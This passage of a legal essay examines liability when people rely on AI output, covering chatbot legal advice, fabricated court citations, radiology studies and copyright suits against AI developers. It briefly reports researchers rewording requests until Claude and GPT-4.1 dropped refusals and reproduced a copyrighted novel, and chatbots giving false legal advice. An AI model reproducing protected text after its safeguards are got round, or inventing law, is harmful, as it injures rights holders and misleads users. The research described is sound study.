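| | The defendant reasonably followed the advice in good faith | Good faith, yes; reasonableness, doubtful |

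The official-statement defence rests on fairness. *Mistake of Law and the MPC* (2014) gives the example of police who advise protesters that they may picket in a particular place, after which the government should not prosecute them for doing so. The defendant must prove the defence. Canadian law has a similar defence, officially induced error, which also requires advice from an appropriate official.

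The Ninth Circuit has extended the defence beyond assurances from civil servants to those from licensed gun dealers. It treats dealers as federal agents for this purpose because the government uses them to collect and give out information about buying firearms. A buyer who has disclosed the relevant facts may therefore rely on a dealer's assurance that the purchase is legal. The case for treating a chatbot on a federal agency's own website the same way would be at least as strong. But Zelenak, in *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance*, noted in 2025 that federal agencies were avoiding chatbots that compose their own answers because they feared the answers would be invented.

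From the autumn of 2023, New York City offered a chatbot to help business owners check local rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that even research tools that draw their answers from legal databases hallucinate (produce false or invented material) at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, so the city could have expected errors.

Reporters soon found that New York City's AI chatbot was giving wrong legal advice. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that its answers included advice that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city.

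The federal defence does not cover a city's advice, so a business owner facing prosecution would need New York's own version, which requires an official statement of the law. According to LexPlug's *People v. Stephens*, a permit that officials issued by mistake was not enough. Advice on a city website that shops may refuse cash looks much more like a statement of law.

Whether it was reasonable to rely on the sentence probably depends on when the owner asked. The Ninth Circuit's test is whether a person who sincerely wanted to obey the law would have accepted the information and "would not have been put on notice to make further inquiries". The Michigan Court of Appeals' *People v. Woods* (2000) similarly denies protection to a citizen who should know better. After the first reports in 2024, New York added a notice that users should not treat the answers as legal advice. It later made visitors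 accept the chatbot's limitations before using it, and took the chatbot down in February 2026. An owner who asked before the notices appeared has a much better argument than one who clicked to accept the limitations.

#### A chatbot in place of a lawyer

Following a lawyer's advice is evidence of good faith, which matters where the crime requires unlawful intent, but it is not a separate defence. Judges may instruct juries the same way about advice from accountants and tax preparers.

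Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence and claimed that lawyer-client privilege protected them. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in Manhattan, let prosecutors read the reports because Claude is not an attorney. Drawing on a law professor's article, he wrote that the privilege depends on trust between a client and a human professional who holds a licence, must act in the client's interest and can be disciplined for misconduct.

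The *Heppner* ruling on privilege does not settle whether a chatbot's advice can be evidence of good faith. Federal law gives accountants no general privilege, yet a client may point to an accountant's advice to show good faith. Rakoff's reasoning still bears on reliance, because clients trust professionals partly because they are licensed and subject to discipline. Under *Heppner*, someone who asks a chatbot whether a scheme is fraudulent also creates a record, open to prosecutors, that the possibility had occurred to him.

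Even a good answer depends on the facts that the user supplies. Straight Arrow's *ChatGPT told him he wouldn’t face charges. Then came the arrest warrant* describes a man in New Jersey who picked up a stranger's phone in a bar and tried, unsuccessfully, to send himself money from it. ChatGPT told him he would not face prosecution, but there was already a warrant for his arrest. The advice also could not have shaped his intent, because he asked for it after the act.

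#### Tax penalties

Courts have come closest to accepting software as an adviser in disputes over civil tax penalties, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can waive for a taxpayer who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. In *Huang v. United States*, heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a woman who was late in reporting gifts from her parents abroad blamed advice from TurboTax, a tax preparation program. The judge let her claim proceed because, as Parker Tax Publishing explains, the Tax Court had already accepted that good-faith reliance on tax software can support reasonable cause. Thomson Reuters' *Foreign gift penalty suit partially survives IRS attempt to dismiss* (2026) reports a similar ruling in May 2026 for Jinming Zhang, who had received $287,108 in wedding gifts from China. Both rulings decided only that the claims could go forward.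 The Tax Court has also held that TurboTax is only as good as the information entered, according to Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025).

Taxpayers who relied on a chatbot will probably fare worse. Zelenak argues that they will never be able to rely on ChatGPT's errors, even to escape a penalty, and notes that they cannot rely on the IRS's own informal guidance for that purpose either. *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024), published by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that helps taxpayers, advises people not to rely solely on AI. In *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause*, Wood (2026) infers from this that the IRS is unlikely to consider it reasonable to rely on AI advice that no professional has checked. But he notes that the most important factor is the taxpayer's effort to report the right amount. By that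 measure, someone who asked a chatbot and then read the form's instructions has a better case than someone who copied the answer onto the return.

### When reliance is careless

Civil negligence law has no list of approved advisers. Under one classic test, from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a person should take a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL.

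Lawyers who file invented citations fail this test badly, because looking up a case takes a few minutes. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also imposes the duty directly. A lawyer who files a document certifies that its legal arguments are sound to the best of the lawyer's knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so a lawyer who made no inquiry cannot plead ignorance.

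In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists ten fabrications. One of the lawyers could not find a case in a conventional database, then used ChatGPT to confirm that the case was real. Digital Trends quotes the judge's finding of "acts of conscious avoidance", which is close to willful blindness and much more serious than carelessness. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

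The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to the legal software company Vaquill. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 at the end of 2025. The count includes cases involving people who represented themselves and leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed.

As the cases have multiplied, judges have lost patience with lawyers who say they did not know the risk. PC Gamer's *Judge sends hangdog lawyer to AI school after he's caught using ChatGPT* reports that a bankruptcy judge thought no lawyer could still be unaware of it. Clients can suffer too. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a lawyer in the *Flycatcher* case who kept filing false citations after the court had challenged him, and argued that "only" 14 of the 60 cases he cited were invented.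 The judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost without a trial. UNC Law Library notes a new state court rule requiring filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

Lawyers are an easy case because they have the training and the databases to check the tool's output. The café owner has neither, but she can paste a line of the jingle into a search engine. For the forager, the possible loss is so large that even a small chance of error would justify asking an expert.

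### When ignoring the tool is careless

Hand also wrote the best-known opinion on failing to use a new tool. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires.

Radiologists now face a harder version of this problem, because they have the tool and sometimes disagree with it. Most malpractice suits settle privately, so researchers have turned to mock jurors. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the main experiment in NEJM AI in June 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, and used two invented lawsuits in which a radiologist had missed either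 bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the others, the radiologist had used an AI tool that either missed the abnormality as well or found it, with or without information about how often the tool was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

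| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |
| The AI also missed the bleed; participants learned its false omission rate | About 33% |

Participants who learned the tool's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong, were more willing to accept that a careful radiologist could also miss the bleed. Learning the error rates also made participants more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted the AI. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right.

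The radiologist's working method also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 participants, who all read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist had overruled it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) found a breach of duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag.

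In both experiments the patient had suffered harm, and where the AI had flagged the scan it was right, so participants judged the radiologist with hindsight. Neither experiment tested how people judge a doctor who trusts a false alarm and operates unnecessarily. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation, because the harm sometimes came after a doctor followed the AI's advice. In that study, a cancer patient deteriorated after receiving either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and the AI had recommended one or the other.

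The 1,202 American participants rated the doctor's decision on a seven-point scale. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had recommended the non-standard dose. A doctor who gave the non-standard dose scored 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if it had not. Following the AI therefore raised the score by about 0.4 points for either dose. The researchers also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. They also thought it less reasonable to reject a standard recommendation than to accept it.

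### What a warning changes

Unlike the radiologist who overrules a flag, the café owner has not seen one. Suppose the chatbot company now delivers the jingle with the notice "This may be copied" and a button marked "Use anyway", and the café owner clicks the button.

Under a negligence standard, the notice counts against her even if she never read it, but recklessness and knowledge depend on what she actually understood. A record of her click proves only that the notice was on her screen, although a jury may infer that she read it.

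If she did read the warning, the next issue is how specific it was. A disclaimer under every answer that AI can make mistakes gives her no information about this jingle. A notice with the song's title and the matching lines side by side lets her see the copying for herself, and if she uses the jingle after that, she can hardly claim ignorance.

Most warnings will fall between these two, and their legal effect depends partly on how often they are right. A user who knows that ten of every hundred flagged jingles are copied is aware of a 10 per cent risk, which may be substantial enough for recklessness but is well short of the high probability that willful blindness requires. A user who knows the figure is ninety and declines to open the match looks much more like Pentalpha, which hid its copying from its own lawyer. The café owner will rarely know the rate, so the court would have to work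 from what she believed.

Ignoring a warning can also be justified. A songwriter who gets the warning about a line she wrote herself has good reason to click through. The café owner is liable for copying even if she knew nothing, but clicking through the warning could make her infringement willful.

Two American prosecutions that Just Security discusses separately suggest how much the detail of a warning matters. Marjorie Knoller had heard that her dogs had killed livestock, and people had advised her to muzzle them. She kept walking them through her building without muzzles, and they killed a neighbour. In 2014, prosecutors charged FedEx with distributing controlled drugs. It had allegedly received warnings from two federal agencies and Congress about online pharmacies that sold drugs without a valid prescription. The government dropped the case four days into the trial without giving a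 reason. By then the judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had dealt regularly with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any pharmacy.

### Choosing the silent tool

If a warning can turn an innocent user into a reckless one, a user who wants to stay innocent has a reason to prefer a tool that gives no warnings. Radiologists have a related reason to defer to the AI even when they think it is wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on the radiology studies, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with it are too serious, and that patients then go through unnecessary scans and anxiety.

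The absence of a warning protects a user only from liability that depends on awareness, however. The café owner is liable for the copying with or without a notice, but a notice lets her change the jingle before she pays for the advertisement. Avoiding AI does not protect a radiologist from liability either. In the first experiment, just over 56 per cent of mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. In the follow-up, 53 per cent found against a radiologist who had read the scan twice and overruled a correct flag. These are separate samples, but they suggest that careful disagreement with AI adds little risk of liability.

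A user who deliberately avoids warnings also takes a legal risk. If the café owner turned off copyright notices after several of them had proved correct, a prosecutor could argue willful blindness. The argument would fail against someone who had bought a cheaper tool without notices, since *Global-Tech* requires a belief about a specific fact. Some of these buyers can still be liable for negligence, as the tug owners were. Once careful people in a trade use a tool that warns them, choosing one that does not may itself be careless.

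Courts can also reduce the legal risk that comes with receiving a warning. They can admit evidence of the tool's error rate, as the radiology experiment supports, and give weight to a record of why the user overrode a flag. Both measures would help users who took the warning seriously more than those who ignored it.

The objection is strongest where the law punishes only people who act knowingly and someone else bears the loss. Suppose an online seller uses AI to write product listings and would rather not find out that a supplier's handbags are counterfeit. Under American law, selling them is a crime only if he knows they are fake. A tool that told him would force him to give up the sales or commit a crime, so he is better off with one that stays silent. Unless prosecutors can show that he already believed the bags were probably fake and avoided checking, he is not guilty, and his customers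 are left with the fakes.

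## Infringement: the user who copies unknowingly and the company whose filter noticed

Unlike the handbag seller, the café owner cannot rely on her ignorance in a civil suit over her jingle, because American copyright law holds direct infringers liable whether or not they know they are infringing. A direct infringer is someone who does something the Copyright Act reserves to the copyright owner, such as copying a song, distributing copies or performing it in public. The song's owner must prove only that it holds a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression.

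In *Buck v. Jewell-LaSalle Realty Co.* (1931), a Kansas City hotel piped radio broadcasts into its rooms and had no way of knowing which song the station would play next. The Supreme Court held that "intention to infringe is not essential" and that the hotel's ignorance of the programme made no difference. Later decisions narrowed what counts as a performance but did not change the rule on intention.

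The café owner's better arguments therefore concern how much she took. Copyright does not protect stock phrases, and a few words may be too little to infringe. If the jingle repeats a distinctive chorus, her good faith is not a defense to infringement.

### What innocence changes

Good faith does affect the damages. A copyright owner who registered in time can choose statutory damages, which the court sets within fixed limits, instead of proving its losses. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 for each work. If the infringement was willful, the maximum rises to $150,000. If the infringer proves that she was not aware, and had no reason to believe, that she was infringing, the court may reduce the award to $200, but not to zero. The café owner's state of mind could in theory change the award by a factor of 750.

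Defendants can easily lose even this relief. Whitney Harper was a teenager when she downloaded songs through a file-sharing program, and she said she had thought it was like listening to internet radio. In *Maverick Recording v. Harper* (2010), the Fifth Circuit refused to treat her as innocent. The Copyright Act gives no weight to a claim of innocence if the defendant had access to published copies with a copyright notice, and the CDs sold in shops had one. She owed $750 for each of 37 songs. Justice Alito, dissenting when the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, saw a strong argument that the provision did not apply to people who download files and never handle the disc.

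A similar provision covers printed works such as sheet music, so a publisher could make the same argument against the café owner. She could answer that the chatbot's reply carried no notice, which may be a result of how the chatbot was trained. Music publishers suing Anthropic allege that its founders compared two programs for extracting text from web pages and chose the one that removed footnotes, owners' names and copyright notices more thoroughly. Anthropic replied that this showed at most that they wanted to remove the notices, not why they wanted to. The judge let the claim go forward.

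### Copying a song that only the model has seen

The owner must still prove copying, because someone who independently writes the same words does not infringe. In 1936 Judge Learned Hand wrote that a man who by some magic composed Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" without ever having known it would be its author. Claimants usually prove copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. The defendant need not consciously remember the work. In 1976 a federal judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" in writing "My Sweet Lord".

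The café owner may truthfully testify that she has never heard the song. Her testimony does not show independent creation, because the model generated the words after training on text that included the lyric. A person who copies from a copy infringes just as one who copies from the original does.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is the closest American precedent. Ross, a legal search start-up, trained its software on questions and answers that a contractor had prepared with the help of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes and rejected its defense of innocent infringement. The appeal was due for argument in June 2026, according to *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026), a post on the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. Ross was less sympathetic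 than the café owner because it had commissioned the material for a competing product, but its liability for copying did not depend on that.

It is hard in practice to find out what the model trained on. A small defendant cannot check, but a claimant suing the developer can ask a court to order disclosure. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge approved such a protocol in September 2026, in the film studios' suit against the image generator Midjourney. The company must copy its training images and videos to cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. Where the output matches a long and distinctive passage, the copyright owner may not need the training data, because coincidence is not a believable explanation.

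### How often models reproduce protected text

Researchers have measured this in several ways, and the rates depend heavily on the book and on how hard the user tries. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) used models with public weights to calculate probabilities instead of sampling answers. At successive points in a book, it gave a model 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and computed the chance that the model would continue with exactly the next 50.

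For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, passages covering about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel had a better than even chance of coming out word for word. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure was 0.13 per cent. Most books in the study had figures closer to Kadrey's than to Rowling's. To have a better than even chance of reproducing a 50-token passage, a model must on average give the correct next token a probability of nearly 99 per cent.

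Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, tested commercial systems that have safeguards against such copying. They asked each model to continue a short opening passage, then kept asking it to go on, and counted only long stretches that matched the book almost exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 per cent of the same Harry Potter novel, and Grok 3 produced 70.3 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers submitted altered versions of the request until each model complied. Claude then produced 95.8 per cent, while GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts and stopped after 4 per cent. Developers have since replaced all four models, and the rates for their successors may differ.

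*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, which Aerni and colleagues presented in 2025, comes closer to the café owner's situation. They gave chatbots ordinary writing tasks and looked for strings of at least 50 characters that also appear on the web. For some models, such strings made up as much as 15 per cent of the text, far more than in human writing on the same tasks. Many of the matches were stock phrases that nobody owns, so the figure overstates infringement. But a few answers consisted entirely of text already online, though no one had asked for a copy.

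### Who made the copy?

The music publisher would usually rather sue the chatbot company than the café. If the company itself copied the lyric when its model generated the answer, it is a direct infringer too, and its liability does not depend on whether anyone read the filter's log.

American courts require "volitional conduct" from a direct infringer, which means the defendant itself, and not merely a customer using its equipment, must have caused the copying. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let subscribers record programmes on its servers, and the Second Circuit held that the subscriber who pressed the button made the copy. A chatbot company can similarly argue that its user, not the company, made the copy.

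The comparison is strained in the jingle case, because the recording service's subscriber chose the programme, whereas the café owner asked for something new and the company's model supplied the old lyric. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers suing Anthropic argue that it acted volitionally and trained Claude on lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for them. Anthropic says it used lyrics to teach its models language patterns and never meant them to repeat the songs. Anthropic's intention would affect whether the copying was fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying, but it is not part of the publishers' basic claim.

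### From the video recorder to the knowledge test

If a court decides that only the user copied, the copyright owner needs secondary liability to hold the company responsible, and the company's state of mind matters. The Copyright Act of 1976 contains no express rule on secondary liability, so judges developed the rules. The standard formula came from *Gershwin Publishing v. Columbia Artists Management* (1971), in which the Second Circuit imposed liability on anyone who knows of infringing activity and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it.

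*Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984) limited when a manufacturer's general knowledge of infringement could make it liable. Universal and Disney sued Sony for selling the Betamax video recorder, which buyers used to copy television programmes. Sony had reason to know that some of them infringed. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial non-infringing uses. Many broadcasters did not mind the recording. Ochoa suggests that testimony from the children's television host Fred Rogers, who was glad that families could watch his programme together later, may have decided the case.

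Two file-sharing cases then showed the limits of that protection. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), the Ninth Circuit held that a service could be liable if it knew of specific infringing files on its system and did nothing. Napster kept a central index of the songs its users offered, so it could look for infringing files. Grokster and StreamCast distributed software without a central index, so they could not see or stop what their users did. The appeals court thought *Sony* protected them.

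The Supreme Court disagreed in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. Grokster* (2005). It held that a company that distributes a device with the object of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows. As evidence of that object, the Court cited that the two companies had courted former Napster users, had not tried to develop filtering tools, and earned more from advertising the more people used the software. In a footnote, it added that failing to filter would not be enough for liability without other evidence of intent.

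Lower courts continued to apply the *Gershwin* test alongside *Grokster*. The Ninth Circuit's version for online services, from *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007), required actual knowledge of specific infringing material and a failure to take "simple measures" to prevent further damage. This test was awkward for a company with a copyright filter, because the filter might give the company that knowledge and also prove that a simple measure existed.

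### *Concord v. Anthropic*

In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, filed in October 2023, eight music publishers, including Concord and several Universal companies, alleged that Claude reproduced their lyrics. They claimed that Anthropic infringed directly and also contributed to infringement by Claude's users. Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the contributory claim in March 2025. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025), the publishers had not pointed to specific infringement by third parties or to Anthropic's knowledge of it.

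A month later they filed an amended complaint that relied on Anthropic's guardrails, the controls meant to stop Claude from outputting protected lyrics. They alleged that Anthropic had adopted the guardrails because it had detected specific instances of infringement, and that it had collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, including copied lyrics, to improve the guardrails. Whenever a prompt triggered a guardrail, they said, Anthropic "became aware of those specific user prompts". They also alleged that Anthropic, in studying how people used Claude, had examined users' attempts to get around the guardrails and cases in which the guardrails had failed and Claude had output lyrics.

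On 6 October 2025, Lee held in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) that these allegations were enough. The publishers had made five arguments about knowledge, and she found the one about guardrails sufficient. She inferred actual knowledge of specific infringement, the more demanding standard, and so did not decide whether "reason to know" would have been enough. Anthropic answered that the allegations were "not true", but a judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to accept properly pleaded facts, and Lee noted that Anthropic could contest them later.

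The allegations would not all have proved the same thing at trial. The allegation that Anthropic studied its guardrails' failures pointed to employees who had read copied lyrics, because people do that work. The claim that Anthropic became aware each time a prompt triggered a guardrail is weaker, because it treats unread signals as the company's knowledge. It also describes the wrong event, since a guardrail that blocks an answer prevents the infringement. The filter in the jingle case, by contrast, logged the match and let the answer through. Lee did not separate these possibilities and did not have to at that stage.

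The decision understandably worried developers, for the reason given in the headline of Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers*. In January 2025, the court had approved an agreement between the same parties that required Anthropic to maintain guardrails, as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) reports. The allegation about why Anthropic first adopted guardrails concerned the period before the suit, so the publishers were not simply using the agreement against Anthropic. Still, a company in its position had to keep running a system whose records might help to prove the case against it.

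### *Cox v. Sony*

The Supreme Court removed most of that danger six months later. Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the record labels sent it 163,148 notices that subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox warned people and suspended some accounts, but it terminated just 32, according to Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy*. Ochoa adds that it cut off hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion for 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on damages but held that Cox had contributed to infringement by continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing.

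On 25 March 2026 all nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, as Grokster did, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use. Cox had discouraged piracy, though feebly, and internet service has many lawful uses. Thomas wrote that making Cox liable merely for failing to cut off infringing accounts would expand liability beyond the Court's precedents.

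Ochoa objects that Thomas ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further contact with customers after selling them recorders and could not know which of them would infringe. An internet provider keeps dealing with its subscribers and can learn which accounts are used to infringe. His objection applies even more strongly to a chatbot company, which also generates the text.

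Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the limit to two routes. She would have kept the common law of aiding and abetting, which makes a person liable for intentionally helping someone else commit a wrong. A court may infer that intent when a defendant knows that harm is substantially certain to result and goes ahead anyway. She thought Cox did not know enough to support that inference. Each notice identified only a connection, so the infringer might be anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served universities, hospitals or smaller internet providers with thousands of users.

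Those gaps would be narrower at a chatbot company, whose records can show the account, the request and the answer together. An employee who saw in those records that one account kept asking for full lyrics, and kept getting them, might have the knowledge that Cox lacked. The café owner's jingle would not be such a case, because one accidental copy gives nobody reason to be sure of another, and she was not trying to infringe. In any event, only two justices took this view.

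### What happened to the AI cases

Within four weeks, the publishers permanently dropped their contributory claim against Anthropic, along with a related claim of vicarious infringement, in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026), filed on 20 April. As a result, nobody tested whether Anthropic's staff had seen the flags. The direct infringement claim, which does not require knowledge, survived. Anthropic declined to agree to the dismissal. Lee paused the case for 90 days to sort out the complications and moved the hearing on the remaining issues from July to 21 October.

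The same publishers reacted differently in a second suit, filed in January 2026 over lyrics that Anthropic had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026), they moved their contributory claim from the company to two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, and added evidence from their depositions. It is easier to look for intent in two people who can testify than in a company. In August Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss the part of the suit about Claude's answers because the complaint gave no example of an infringing answer.

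In New York, *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* abandoned their claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users. The publisher Ziff Davis did the same for the models then at issue. The newspapers then tried to add new theories of contributory liability against Microsoft, but Judge Sidney Stein refused because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*). His ruling was procedural, so it does not show that the new theories lacked merit.

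A claim against Nvidia survived in *Nazemian v. Nvidia*, where authors objected to scripts inside a larger software kit for building language models. The scripts allegedly downloaded and prepared The Pile, a dataset that included pirated books. Nvidia pointed to the kit's many lawful uses, much as Cox had pointed to the internet's. In May 2026 the court considered the scripts rather than the whole kit and found it plausible that they had no lawful use, which would make them tailored to infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm, stresses that the plaintiffs have yet to prove any of this.

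That ruling does little to help the owner of the lyric in the jingle. A chatbot writes recipes and letters as well as songs, and no part of it exists only to repeat lyrics. If owners could always divide a service into small enough parts, one part would usually look tailored to infringement, and *Cox* would give providers very little protection. It makes more sense to judge a script written to fetch one dataset separately than to do the same with the portion of a model's weights that reproduces a chorus.

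Two other decisions went further in the owners' favour. In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, a photographer had sent more than a hundred notices about specific images, and Twitter allegedly did nothing. The judge distinguished Cox as a company that had at least tried to discourage infringement. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a California court let Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. proceed with direct and secondary claims against MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the video generator Hailuo. The defendants had raised *Cox*. Like the Nvidia ruling, both decisions took the claimants' allegations as true.

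The studios' suit against Midjourney raises the same issue about images of film characters. Midjourney moved for judgment on the contributory claim in July 2026. According to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026), it argued that neither studio had alleged the affirmative encouragement that inducement requires. The studios responded that *Cox* does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement. By 25 August Midjourney had replied that the studios mischaracterised its service and that encouragement must be "clear" and "affirmative". While the motion awaited a ruling, the parties continued exchanging evidence under the September protocol.

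### What a filter's log now proves

Before *Cox*, an entry in the match log could prove the knowledge needed for a contributory claim, provided that somebody had read it. Under the majority's rule, that knowledge is not enough by itself. Suppose a chatbot company's reviewer opens ten thousand entries, recognises every lyric and does nothing. Her review proves knowledge, but the company has neither encouraged copying nor built a service that is useless for anything else. Ochoa reads the opinion the same way and thinks that, taken literally, it protects even a company that knows of specific infringing files. A copyright owner relying on the Twitter ruling could compare an opened entry to an ignored notice, but that ruling is hard to reconcile with Thomas's treatment of 163,148 notices.

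The filter and its log still matter in other parts of the law. *Cox* did not change vicarious infringement, which requires no knowledge, only the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it. A working filter is good evidence of the ability to supervise, whether or not anyone reads its log. If the company is a direct infringer, a reviewer who saw the logged match and let the jingle go out has helped make the infringement willful, which can increase damages.

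*Cox* also did not make the filter a defence. Liability for direct infringement is strict, so a company whose filter stops 999 copied lyrics is still liable for the one that gets through. Against a claim of inducement, a filter helps to show that the company discouraged copying, as Cox's warnings did. But a company that never promoted infringement does not need a filter to defeat that claim, because under *Grokster* failing to install one is not enough by itself to prove inducement.

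Fair use is the exception. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, and he noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to keep infringing copies from reaching them. The plaintiffs had not alleged any infringing output. A filter that blocks infringing copies could already help a fair use defense before *Cox*, but one that only keeps a record, like the filter in the jingle case, does not.

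### Britain and Germany

British and German law also hold the direct copier liable without knowledge, but they treat state of mind differently in damages and in claims against companies.

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop copying | No knowledge needed | No knowledge needed | No knowledge needed |
| Damages from a direct copier | Owed even by an innocent copier, at a reduced statutory minimum | None if the copier neither knew nor had reason to believe that copyright existed in the work | Owed if the copier was intentional or negligent |
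| State of mind for a company one step removed | Intent, through inducement or a tailored service | Knowledge or "reason to believe", for dealing in infringing copies | The Munich court treated the chatbot's operator as the copier |

In Britain, "secondary infringement" has a narrower meaning than American secondary liability. It covers people who import, possess in the course of business, sell or distribute an article that they know or have reason to believe is an infringing copy. Under *LA Gear v Hi-Tec Sports* (1992), "reason to believe" requires the defendant to know facts from which a reasonable person would arrive at the belief, and facts that would only raise a suspicion are not enough. The test is objective only about the conclusion. The defendant must actually know the facts, so the test helps little against a company whose staff have never opened the log. An employee who reads an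 entry showing the song and the jingle side by side does know the facts, and it is no defence that she drew no conclusion from them.

The photo agency Getty Images relied on these provisions against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had to drop its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about outputs, because Stability had blocked the prompts in question and Getty had in effect obtained the order it wanted. Logging the prompts without blocking them would not have had this effect.

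That left Getty's argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, which Stability had imported. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an "article" could be something intangible, such as software. But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store the photographs and never had, so the model was not a copy of them, whatever Stability believed about it. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over watermarks that appeared in some early images. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

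A week after the British judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued over nine well-known songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos durch die Nacht". ChatGPT had produced the lyrics, with some errors, in response to simple requests. The parties agreed that the songs had been in the training data, so access was easy to prove, and the court ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and too distinctive. It held that the model's parameters were a copy of the lyrics because they contained them in a reproducible form, and that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover this copy.

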